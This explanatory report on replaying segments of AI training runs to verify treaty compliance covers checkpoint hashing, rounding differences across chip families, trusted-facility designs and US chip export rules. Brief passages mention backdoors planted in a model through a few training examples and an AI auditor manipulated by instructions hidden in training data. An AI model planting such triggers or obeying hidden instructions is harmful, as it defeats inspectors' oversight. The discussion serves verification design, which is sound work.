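# Replay facilities for checking AI training when treaty parties use different chips

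## Replaying a training run and why the chips matter

Replay is a proposed method for checking a state's or company's claims about how it trained an AI model. An inspector reruns a few short stretches of the training on separate machines and checks whether the declared data and settings produce the declared results. The *inspected party* is the state or company whose training is being checked. The *inspector* is another state, or an international body acting for several.

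Replay could help inspectors because they can learn little about a training run from outside a data center. As Shavit pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a permitted training run and a forbidden one need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. For example, a treaty might forbid training a model on software for breaking into computers, or limit how much of the training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Inspectors couldn't check compliance with either rule by counting the chips in the building.

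No known agreement in force uses replay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, lists re-running part of a data center's logged work as an option in its *Summary* of verification methods, written for the case that world leaders agree to halt or limit AI development. The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government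 has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). These accounts do not mention inspecting training runs.

### How a replay works

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the chips process a batch of data, compute how to change each weight to make the model's output a little better, apply the changes, and go on to the next batch. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Every k updates, the developer saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and the state of the optimizer. The optimizer is the rule that computes each change. Common optimizers keep running averages from earlier updates, so nobody can resume a run correctly from the weights alone. The checkpoints form the series W_0, W_k, W_{2k} and so on.

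Before any checking begins, the inspected party must commit to its files by giving the inspector hashes of its checkpoints, its data batches in the order it used them, and its settings, including the code and the random seed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. The inspector can't reconstruct the files from their hashes, but the inspected party can no longer replace a file with a more innocent-looking one, because the hashes wouldn't match.

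Only then does the inspector name a segment, say the one from W_i to W_{i+k}. The inspected party brings the real files to the *replay facility*, a guarded site whose machines both sides accept (Shavit calls them a trusted cluster). Those machines hash the files and compare the strings with the ones the inspector already has. Then they load W_i, apply k updates with the declared data, and arrive at a checkpoint of their own, W′_{i+k}. The segment passes if

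‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

The bars denote ordinary straight-line distance, taken over all the weights. The symbol ε is the *tolerance*, the largest difference that the inspector will attribute to rounding error. The facility reports a pass or a fail, and a fail leads to an investigation. After a pass, the same machines can run agreed programs that check the data and the model against the treaty's rules, still without revealing either to the inspector.

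Inspectors can limit the computation they need by replaying a random sample of segments. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the inspected party has falsified 500 of them. An inspector who replays 60 segments at random has about a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one false one, using 0.6 percent of the original computation. But if only one segment is false, the same 60 replays have only a 0.6 percent chance of finding it, and one segment may be enough to do harm. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior, with only a few pieces of training data.

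An inspected party might also forge a training record that passes the checks. Shavit based the core of the procedure on proof of learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 so that developers could prove a model was theirs. Other researchers later built fake training records that passed that scheme's checks. A treaty would face a tougher opponent, since a cheating state knows its model's true history and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit suggested that the inspected party commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know the resulting weights. It could also have to derive its starting weights from a short seed and a public random-number generator, which would stop it from presenting the second half of a long run as a new run. Committing to data early is harder in reinforcement learning, where much of the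 data is generated during the run. Shavit left the design of a provably secure and efficient protocol as an open problem.

A replay by itself also cannot expose training that the inspected party never declared. To catch such training, Shavit proposed that firmware on each chip pause at random moments to store a hash of the weights in memory. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips. The inspected party would have to produce training records that account for every hash the inspectors found, and replay would test those records.

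### Why an honest replay can fail to match

Rounding makes a training run harder to replay, because it means the same calculation doesn't always give the same answer. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it rounds the result of nearly every operation to the nearest value its format can hold.

Bfloat16, a 16-bit format in wide use for AI training, keeps 8 significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 that leaves only the even numbers. Now add 1 to 256. The exact answer, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. Add another 1 and the same thing happens. If the chip adds the two ones together first, though, it gets 2, and 256 plus 2 is a number the format can hold:

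(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Both answers follow the rules of the format. Chips commonly keep running totals in a wider format with 24 significant digits, which makes the difference between answers much smaller but does not remove it.

The order of addition matters so much because training consists largely of sums. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them. Adding them one after another would leave most of a chip's circuits idle, so the chip splits the sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and then combines the partial totals. Where it splits the sum depends on the size of its arithmetic units, its memory and the routine the software library picks for a matrix of that shape. Donaghy and colleagues trained a small language model called Open-1B so that outsiders could replay any step of its training.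 They contrast a GPU that spreads one sum over thousands of lanes with an ordinary processor that works through it from end to end. A training cluster also averages the updates that many chips have computed, and a replay facility with fewer chips may well combine them in another order.

Addition order is the main cause of mismatches between chips, but Donaghy and colleagues describe several others. Many chips can multiply and add in one fused instruction, which rounds once, while separate instructions round twice. Take 129 × 129 − 16,640 in bfloat16. The exact product is 16,641, which the format can't hold, so a chip that rounds after multiplying gets 16,640 and a final result of 0, while a chip that fuses the two operations gets 1. Compilers select fused or separate instructions automatically, and the selection varies with the hardware. Apple's GPUs also treat extremely small numbers as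 zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.

Training code often draws random numbers, for example to shuffle data, and the built-in generators on different chips produce different sequences from the same seed. Two runs that draw different numbers diverge immediately, by more than any reasonable tolerance would allow, so the parties would have to agree on a common generator before training began.

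Rounding differences start out tiny, but each update begins from the weights that the last one produced, so a discrepancy in the final digit affects every later update. Shavit expected even two repetitions of the same run to drift apart gradually, which is why the tolerance has to depend on k. An inspector can limit the drift by asking for shorter segments, but the inspected party then has to save more checkpoints, and a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

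### Same machine, different machine

*Determinism* means that a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Most machine-learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, which is usually slower. *Bitwise reproducibility* means that the result is the same to the last bit on different kinds of hardware. Determinism does not guarantee this, because a run can give one result every time on one company's chip and a different result every time on another's.

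If the original training was deterministic and the replay machines have the same chip model and setup, the replay has a fair chance of matching exactly. An inspector could then set the tolerance to zero and simply compare two hashes. On a different kind of chip, a deterministic replay will give the same result every time, but that result will differ slightly from the declared one whether or not anybody cheated.

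AI chips come in *accelerator families*, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, each with its own arithmetic units and software. A treaty between rivals would probably have to deal with more than one family. Washington limits China's purchases of Nvidia's chips, and according to AsiaOne, the US treasury secretary said in November that China was ordering few of even the permitted chips because it was trying to build its own.

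If the inspected party trained on a chip from another family, an inspector can obtain that chip and build the replay facility from *matched hardware*. The inspector can also replay the run on whatever chip is available and accept a tolerance wide enough for legitimate rounding differences, at the risk that cheating will fall within it too. Or the parties can agree in advance on one *canonical arithmetic*, a fixed specification of every operation, its order and its rounding, and require all chips to follow it even where that slows them down.

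### What each side has to fear

Even if the numbers can be made to match, the machines in the replay facility still have to satisfy two parties who suspect each other and worry about different things.

The inspector worries that the inspected party may have tampered with the chips or the software that drives them, which could make the facility report a false match. A false mismatch would also be serious, because it would lead to an investigation of a party that had kept the rules. The inspected party's main concern is a leak. A checkpoint is, for practical purposes, the model itself, so anyone who copies one gets the product of an enormous investment, and the training data may be secret as well. To address both parties' concerns, Shavit's proposal asks for a facility whose arithmetic the inspector can trust, and for assurance to the inspected party that the machines have no link to the outside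 world and keep nothing after the replay.

These demands conflict. An inspector who suspects tampering will want to open the machines, attach instruments, and perhaps take a chip away for study. The inspected party will strongly object to letting a chip that has held its model weights leave the building.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need for a shared facility, because it lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Shavit judged in 2023 that these techniques could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which shields data from whoever operates the machine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes it as already usable for some checks but unlikely to withstand every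 attack a state could mount. The board also lists neutral data centers that the parties would build and guard together. It found that experts disagreed widely on whether rival states could rely on verification features inside the chips themselves. Optimists spoke of reaching production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it could not be done.

The choice of chip makes the trust problem harder. If a Chinese developer trains on Ascend, the best match for the replay is a Huawei machine, so an American inspector would have to rely on hardware designed in the country under inspection. If the replay runs on Nvidia chips instead, the Chinese developer has to load its weights into American hardware.

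## Proposals for who owns and guards the replay machines

The easiest place to replay a training run is the data center where it happened, because the matching chips and the right software are already there and no secret files have to leave. But the inspected party controls the building, the machines and the programs that report the result, so an inspector who accepted a replay there would still be relying on that party's word.

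In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the US research organization RAND that draws on 18 interviews with experts, Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that inspectors need the heaviest precautions when the inspected party operates hardware from suppliers the inspectors distrust. Simpler precautions may be enough if the inspectors run the machines themselves.

Most published designs therefore move the replay to other machines. They differ on who should own those machines, where the machines should be located, and whether two rival states could ever trust the same chip.

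### A facility that both sides trust

Shavit's trusted cluster needs only enough chips to replay short stretches of training. A third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it jointly if they couldn't agree on a third party. He also suggested building one cluster for each type of training chip, to avoid compatibility problems with the machines that did the original training.

Shavit warned in a footnote that keeping such compatible clusters running might prove quite challenging. He also expected the inspected party to make its training repeatable, apart from low-level noise, on similar but not identical hardware. He called this a nontrivial technical problem in itself.

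To get around this difficulty, Shavit sketched a method that needs less replay. After receiving the training record, the inspector would question the inspected party about a segment. For example, it might ask for a series of extra checkpoints between W_i and W_{i+k}, each with a lower error on the training task than the one before. An honest developer could recompute these in its own data center, while a forger might be unable to produce valid ones. The neutral cluster would then only have to check the answers confidentially, which takes far less equipment than training. Shavit suggested this for future research and did not show that there are questions only an honest party can answer.

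He also worried about cost. He expected the cost of running the whole system to grow in proportion to the amount of training inspected, and he thought developers would accept an extra 1 percent on their computing bill much more readily than an extra 20 percent. Keeping a facility ready for every type of chip would raise that percentage.

The proposal leaves open how two rivals would come to trust the machines. Shavit set aside supply-chain attacks, in which somebody alters a chip before delivery, as too large a problem for his paper. Joint oversight doesn't solve this problem, because guards from both countries can stop anyone from opening a rack but can't tell whether its chips were altered before it arrived.

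Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine in more detail what such trust would require. They consider a case where the parties are the United States and China, and each is willing to spend heavily on cheating. They argue that much of the hardware in a shared data center is then likely to be suspect by default. The parties would need confidence that none of the many companies in the supply chain, such as the manufacturer TSMC, the memory maker Micron, Nvidia and Intel, had built in a weakness. Open-source processors, whose designs anyone can examine, offer a precedent, but they are far slower than the best AI chips.

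They rate the feasibility of a mutually trusted data center as "medium" and estimate that developing one would take one to six years. The range is wide because the parties could take different approaches. At the slow end, the parties might have to design new AI chips with better security and construct a building in a neutral country, and the technical collaboration alone could take years.

The quicker proposals rely on people and procedures. The parties could limit how much information leaves the building and staff it with people who have little contact with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest that inspectors who read a developer's code might live on site for a while, with restricted communication with their home country. If AI keeps advancing quickly, the secrets these people carry home may be out of date within months or a couple of years. Several layers of ordinary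 security might then be enough, even around chips that nobody fully trusts. Governments would need more political will for this approach, because it would let outsiders near information that Scher and Thiergart compare in sensitivity to the locations of nuclear weapons.

Work on a shared data center has to begin before a treaty does. Scher and Thiergart list such a center among the things governments can't produce quickly in a crisis. Shavit saw a use for one even before a treaty, since outside auditors could examine a company's models there without any risk of leaking the weights.

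### The inspector's chips in a room the inspected party guards

Both sides need to trust the machines in a shared facility, so Baker and colleagues divide responsibility for them according to what each side fears. The inspector provides, physically secures and operates the chips and other computing equipment, because it fears a false result. The inspected party fears a leak, so it supervises how the inspector uses the cluster and controls everything that leaves it.

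The inspector's machines stand in an inner room, and a guard whom the inspected party trusts manages the space around it. The guard can block wires and radio signals, perhaps with a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops electromagnetic waves. The guard also searches staff for storage devices as they leave and checks that the operators' screens show only what they should. Somebody might still bribe a guard, but the inspected party already runs that risk in its own data centers.

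A thousand pass-or-fail verdicts fit in 125 bytes, while a large checkpoint takes up terabytes. If the guard limits outgoing data to roughly the size of the verdicts, the inspector can't take the model out through that channel. Baker and colleagues add that an inspected party that knows the inspector's tests can often work out what the verdicts should be, and can then check the content of the outgoing data as well as the amount.

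Secret tests would weaken this second check. Baker and colleagues think the best system might publish some of its methods for outside scrutiny and keep others confidential, so that a cheating party can't prepare for all of them. But the inspected party would have to load its weights into a machine running a test it hasn't seen, and it can't predict that test's output. The parties would probably have to limit secret tests to very short answers.

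The parties also have to decide who or what carries out the tests. Fixed software reveals the least, but its developers must foresee every kind of record it will have to check. Human auditors can investigate anything odd, but they remember what they have seen. An AI auditor could also adapt its tests, and the parties could erase its memory afterwards, but the inspected party might try to manipulate it with instructions hidden in the training data.

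The arrangement assumes that the inspector can find chips that it trusts and that can run the replay. This assumption fails if the inspector needs the same type of chip that was used in training and that chip comes from the inspected party's own country. A hidden backdoor in the chip could then compromise the replay, no matter who owns the chip or guards the room.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected party could convert its code to run on the inspector's usual hardware, so the inspector could check whether the two kinds of chip give roughly the same results. To go undetected, a backdoor would then have to produce false results close to the true ones. The inspector could also model the suspect chip's expected performance and compare it with physical measurements such as power use. A third option is emulation, in which software reproduces one chip's exact rounding on a different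 chip, but one of the experts they interviewed estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times. At that rate, a segment that takes one minute on the real chip would take about a week.

Owning the machines gives the inspector some advantages even when the AI chips are suspect. The inspector can surround those chips with ordinary processors and network chips from suppliers it trusts. It can buy from several suppliers and compare the results, which would expose a backdoor that only one of them had planted. If it learns of a weakness, it might have a small number of corrected chips made, which would cost far less than replacing every chip in the inspected party's data centers.

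The inspected party has less protection against false accusations, because the inspector runs the calculation and could report a mismatch that never occurred. The inspected party can repeat the segment at home with its own copies of the files, but others would have to trust its machines over the inspector's. A third-party inspector would have less reason to cheat, though Baker and colleagues note that such a body might take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. For interviews with a developer's staff, they suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries as interviewers. The two governments could choose the operators of a replay cluster in a similar way.

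### Giving up on chips that both sides trust

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, Cankaya advises researchers to put far less effort into AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Proving that a complex chip contains no hidden circuit is very hard, and nuclear arms control engineers spent decades trying to build shared electronics with little success. Cankaya says a state should distrust every chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

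Few countries can make an advanced AI chip, so Cankaya proposes to make replay possible for the others under that rule by dividing the work between two devices. The *instructor* is a small, simple device that selects the calculations and checks the answers. The side that relies on it builds it or has some other strong reason to trust it. The *executor* is an ordinary AI accelerator that does the heavy arithmetic, and nobody has to trust it.

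Cankaya explains the scheme with a model that is generating text, but it also covers training. For one training segment, it would work like this:

1. The inspected party supplies the starting checkpoint W_i, the data batches and the settings. The instructor hashes them and compares the results with the hashes that the inspector already holds. It also checks that both sides have signed the code.
2. The instructor sends these inputs to the executor. It does not send the claimed result, W_{i+k}.
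3. The executor carries out the k updates and returns its own result, W′_{i+k}.
4. The instructor compares this with the claimed result and records a pass or a fail.

The instructor guards against a rigged executor by withholding the inspected party's claimed answer. Suppose the inspected party declares that 37 × 43 = 1,601, when the correct answer is 1,591. The instructor sends the executor only 37 and 43. An honest executor returns 1,591, which exposes the false claim. An executor rigged to cover up for the inspected party would have to return 1,601, but it can't copy that number because nobody has sent it. The inspected party might still defeat the scheme with a trojan that it could signal through its own training data, since that data is among the inputs.

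An inspector would also have to consider the order of the replays. The starting checkpoint of one segment is the claimed answer to the segment before it. If the executor replayed the later segment first and kept a copy of its starting checkpoint, it would have the claimed answer to the earlier one. The inspector could prevent this by having the executor replay neighboring segments in order or by clearing its memory between them.

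The instructor's task is simplest when the replay should match exactly. It can hash the executor's result and compare that with the hash the inspected party committed to earlier, so the claimed checkpoint never has to enter the facility. If the parties allow a tolerance, the instructor has to read both checkpoints and add up the differences over every weight. The arithmetic is still simple, but terabytes of data must pass through a device whose main advantage is its small size.

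#### Running the replay on each side's machines

The inspected party may suspect that an instructor the inspector trusts will leak data or fabricate a mismatch. Cankaya therefore wants each side to have its own instructor and executor, and recommends at least three separate clusters, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All would be inside the inspected party's data center, each cut off from outside networks. Together they might fill as few as three server racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a whole data center.

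Every cluster receives the same inputs and produces its own verdict. No verdict is released until all the clusters' verdicts match. To get a false pass, the inspected party would have to corrupt both the inspector's cluster and the third party's so that they gave the same wrong answer. This is hard only if the clusters are different enough, so Cankaya wants their components to come from independent suppliers and their software to share little code.

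A check can end badly in three ways. If the inspected party can't produce a file that matches an earlier hash, it fails the check. If the replay doesn't reproduce the declared result, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have a fault, and the parties investigate. If the clusters disagree with each other, no result is released and the parties also investigate. Cankaya leaves the details of the investigation to be worked out, but says it needs agreed stages and must conclude that the cause was either a fault or cheating.

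Differences in rounding could trigger such investigations even when nobody had cheated. For example, if the tolerance is 1.0 and an honest segment comes out at distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 on three clusters with different chips, it passes on two clusters and fails on the third. To prevent this, Cankaya wants a precise replay and asks the inspected party to record the chip model, the software versions, the batch sizes and how it divided the work among chips. According to the overview, the replay can use those details to reproduce the original rounding without identical hardware.

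#### Checking what comes out

The inspector's cluster handles the inspected party's weights and data, so its outgoing line needs as much care as the calculation. Cankaya's checks on that line rely on parts that contain no digital logic. An optical splitter, for instance, can consist of two glass fibers fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, and because it has no memory, either side can take it to a laboratory without carrying off secrets.

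Before a verdict from the inspector's cluster leaves the facility, a splitter sends a copy to the inspected party, which compares it with the result from its own machines. The light carrying the verdict could also carry a second message in its timing or wavelength, so the inspected party runs a relay that turns the signal into electricity and back into light, and sends it on in batches or at random moments. Because the relay could change the verdict, another splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to the inspector's cluster, which compares it with what it sent. Incoming requests travel over a one-way link that has a laser only at the sending end.

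A small leak remains. The inspector's cluster could deliberately report a wrong verdict, so that the clusters disagree and no result is released, and the inspector could treat the missing result as a signal. Each replay could leak one bit this way, so a cluster that was free to fail as often as it liked could send up to 60 bits in a round of 60 replays. If the parties allowed no more than two faults per round, there would be 1,831 possible patterns, which is just under 11 bits. That is far less information than a checkpoint contains, but it is enough to answer several yes-or-no questions about a secret model, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter.

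The inspected party will also want proof that the machines keep nothing afterwards. Cankaya describes a way to clear memory that could work here, by filling all of a machine's memory with random data that can't be compressed and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine can produce them quickly, it has no room left for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. Drives can also have spare capacity that the random data doesn't reach.

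The overview cites TrustGuard as a sign that the approach can work. In this design, a small "sentry" rechecks an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting any output through. Its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype sentry from about 3,500 lines of hardware code. However, TrustGuard has a single sentry that everyone must trust, and the full system for rival states has not been built. Cankaya lists several basic questions as open, including how to install the machines securely, how to power them, and which device should create the input signal before it is split among the clusters.

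### The four arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who could falsify a result | Who could leak data | Does it need matched hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspected party's chips on its own site | The inspected party, which controls the chips, the software and the report | Visiting inspectors or their instruments | It already has it, since the original machines are there |
| The inspector's chips, with the inspected party guarding the room (Baker and colleagues) | The inspector; also the inspected party, if the chips come from its own suppliers | The inspector's operators or equipment, if they get past the guards | Yes for an exact match; otherwise the inspector needs converted code and a tolerance, or emulation |
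| A neutral facility (Shavit; Scher and Thiergart) | The operator, or anyone who tampered with the chips before delivery | The operator, its staff or the same tamperer | Preferably; Shavit suggests one cluster per chip type |
| Parallel runs on both sides' machines (Cankaya) | Neither side alone, if the clusters share no weakness; either can force a disagreement | The inspector or the third party, through hidden signals or deliberate faults | No, if every cluster can reproduce the original rounding; otherwise honest clusters may disagree |

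Parallel runs give the best protection against a false pass, but they put the inspected party's weights on more machines. The third-party cluster cannot break a tie, because a single disagreement holds back the verdict. Including it means that a cheat would have to corrupt one more machine, but it also puts the inspected party's secrets on another computer that someone else programmed. A state that worries more about theft than about false accusations might prefer to use only the inspector's machines, in a room guarded by the state itself.

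The designs also differ on location. With a facility inside each data center, secret files never have to leave the data center, even in encrypted form. But each facility is another place where something can leak, and the parties have to staff each one with guards and inspectors. A single shared site is easier to guard, but the inspected party has to transport its most valuable files there. Cankaya prefers a facility in each data center to protect the inspected party's secrets, but leaves the authorities behind a treaty to decide which arrangement would be secure enough.

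The parties could also combine these arrangements. For example, a neutral facility could house a separate instructor for each side, so that neither would have to trust the host's accelerators. The host would still be responsible for preventing people or signals from carrying the data out. If zero-knowledge proofs eventually become efficient enough for large training runs, they could replace the facility.

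### How one cluster per chip type adds up

Shavit's idea of a cluster for every type of chip could require many clusters. A chip's generation matters as well as its family, because a company may change the arithmetic units from one generation to the next. If a treaty covers three accelerator families, and developers train on three generations of each, the facility needs nine clusters. Suppose each company also releases a new generation every year, and inspectors can ask to replay old runs for two years after developers stop using a chip. The facility then has to keep five generations of each family, or 15 clusters. If the inspected party, the inspector and a third party each want a matched set, the total is 45.

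The replays might need only a fraction of this equipment. Replaying 0.6 percent of a training run that keeps 20,000 chips busy for 90 days would take 10,800 chip-days, which a cluster of 256 chips could finish in about six weeks if the model fits in its memory. If all developers used the same chip, one such cluster could check eight of these runs in a year. With 15 chip types, the parties would need 15 clusters, or 3,840 chips, to be ready for the same eight runs, and at least seven of the clusters would be idle.

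These figures are invented, and 3,840 chips is a small number compared with the 20,000 in a single training run. The cost of buying the chips may be a smaller problem than maintaining and checking them, because each type needs its own spare parts, old software versions and examination for tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that getting a trusted data center in the first place would take one to six years. If even one year of that work had to be repeated for each new generation of chips, the examiners would barely finish with one generation before the next arrived.

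Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector could save money by copying only individual pods, the groups of closely linked chips that developers combine into larger clusters. This makes each replay cluster smaller, but the parties still need one for each type of chip.

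## What each side trains on and what an inspector may buy

A replay facility built on matched hardware needs every type of chip that developers under the treaty train on. Leading developers in the United States and China already use at least four accelerator families, and more are coming. An inspector can't simply buy them all, because both governments restrict the trade in AI chips and some manufacturers mostly rent theirs out.

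### American developers use several families

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI, Meta and xAI have trained mainly on Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed to buy large numbers of AMD's GPUs and to develop its own chip with Broadcom. It expected the first chips from each deal in the second half of 2026.

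An American inspector would therefore have trouble matching chips even when checking American companies. With only Nvidia machines, it might be able to reproduce a run at xAI exactly, but not one at Google. Anthropic would have to declare which chip family it used for each part of its training, since it uses three and could pretrain a model on one and do the later reinforcement learning on another.

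Nvidia's chips are the easiest to buy because many server makers sell them. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their TPUs and Trainium chips in their own data centers and rented them out through the cloud. For a matched replay of a Gemini run, the inspector would probably need machines from Google, the company under inspection. The inspector would have reason to distrust those machines, much as an American inspector checking Chinese training might distrust machines from Huawei.

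### Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95 percent of China's AI chip market before Washington restricted exports, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), ChinaTechNews' reprint of an Associated Press report. Estimates of Nvidia's 2025 share differ. The brokerage Bernstein put it at about 40 percent, roughly level with Huawei's, and predicted that in 2026 Nvidia would fall to about 8 percent while Huawei rose to about 50 percent. Kok, Yew and Ng reported in *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) that an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put Nvidia's 2025 share at 55 percent.

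A company's share of one year's sales is a poor guide to the chips already in data centers, which developers keep using for years. Training has also moved to domestic chips more slowly than *inference*, which means running a finished model. Analysts told the Associated Press in June that training advanced models such as DeepSeek's still depended on Nvidia. DeepSeek says it adapted its V4 model, released in April, for Huawei's Ascend chips, but a model can run on Ascend chips without having been trained on them. Huawei has shown that large-scale training on Ascend is possible. In 2025 it described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of the chips.

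In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute explained why switching chips is difficult. A large training run needs thousands or tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably for months, and a developer who changes hardware must rework its software and the way data moves between the chips. Chen thought the Nvidia H20 and H200 chips already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another 6 to 12 months, but that companies would struggle when they needed bigger clusters for their next flagship models.

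Domestic manufacturers can't quickly fill the gap. Kok and colleagues quote an equity strategist who said that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. An inspector who wanted a few hundred Ascend chips would face the same wait unless Beijing gave the order priority.

#### Chips rented abroad

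Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips that they couldn't import. The Hutong analyst estimated that data centers abroad supplied roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes one rental deal, in which ByteDance, TikTok's owner, used a data center in Norway. A Singapore subsidiary signed the contract with Nscale, a British cloud company.

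Before the United States announced new restrictions on November 16, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this foreign capacity would almost triple during 2027, from the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips to 2.8 million. Tencent's president has since said that the company's next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said Alibaba might scale back its long-term plans for data centers. According to Kok and colleagues, at least two companies that build Nvidia servers have suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

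An inspector checking a Chinese developer's past year of training might therefore find records from older Nvidia chips in China, newer Nvidia chips rented overseas, and Ascend chips. If the American restrictions hold, more of the later records will come from Ascend chips. The inspector would still need working Nvidia machines as long as it had the right to check the earlier training.

### Four years of changing American rules

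The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules on exporting AI chips. In October 2022 it began requiring licenses to send the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia then designed slower versions that stayed under the limits, and BIS tightened them in 2023. BIS said the new rules would reinforce the restrictions on China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own.

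In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, according to BIS, a new control on the unpublished weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The policy then loosened further. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if it paid 25 percent of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The formal rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, replaced BIS's presumption that it would refuse such licenses with case-by-case review.

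The rule covers chips with a *total processing performance* (TPP) below 21,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the rule doesn't cover it.

Suppose a Chinese agency wants to build replay machines in Beijing to check American training runs. It can apply for H200s with some hope of success, but BIS still applies a presumption of denial to the newer chips that American developers now use. Building the facility abroad wouldn't help, because in other countries BIS applies that presumption even to H200s if the buyer is headquartered in China.

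The conditions of an H200 license could also worry a Chinese inspector. An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export, and it must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. BIS wants it to confirm that the chips are no faster than the license allows, but an inspector who fears tampering might not want an American laboratory handling the chips just before delivery. The buyer must also screen remote users, and the applicant must list those in China and several other countries.

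Nvidia shipped chips under these licenses. Global Times reported that the company sent China $2.4 billion worth of chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in one quarter. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the shipments had stopped, and the company assumed no data-center computing sales to China in its forecast for the next quarter.

### Could a neutral facility use Nvidia chips without a license?

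An alternative is a facility in a third country that holds Nvidia chips and replays training runs on China's behalf. Until November 2026, American law largely allowed this. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Norway could buy chips lawfully and then let a Chinese customer use them remotely.

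BIS narrowed that freedom with a rule it announced in mid-November and put into effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export limits. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, "wherever located," that will give significant computing power "to or for an entity headquartered in" China. The rule also covers entities headquartered in other countries under a US arms embargo or in Macau, and subsidiaries of companies based in any of these places.

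Under these rules as written, an international body could probably run a small replay facility without a license in the right country. A large facility would probably need a license, or at least a written opinion from BIS that it didn't need one. If a Chinese agency owned the machines, the facility would need a license at any size, and BIS would probably refuse it.

#### How large is "significant"?

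*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equivalent to about 750 H200s or 333 B200s. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway have a combined TPP of about 72 million, six times the threshold.

A replay facility can be much smaller than a commercial data center. A cluster of 256 H200s, the size used in the earlier example, has a TPP of about 4 million, a third of the threshold. A cluster of 256 B200s has 9.2 million. If the same building holds both, the total is 13.3 million, which exceeds the threshold. Because a replay facility needs a separate cluster for each generation of chip, even a modest one could fall under the licensing system.

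Splitting the machines between two countries might help keep each site under the threshold. The threshold also applies across "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Two replay facilities with no outside connection wouldn't fit that description. The firm calls the threshold and the method for adding sites together key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

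#### Which country, and who owns the machines?

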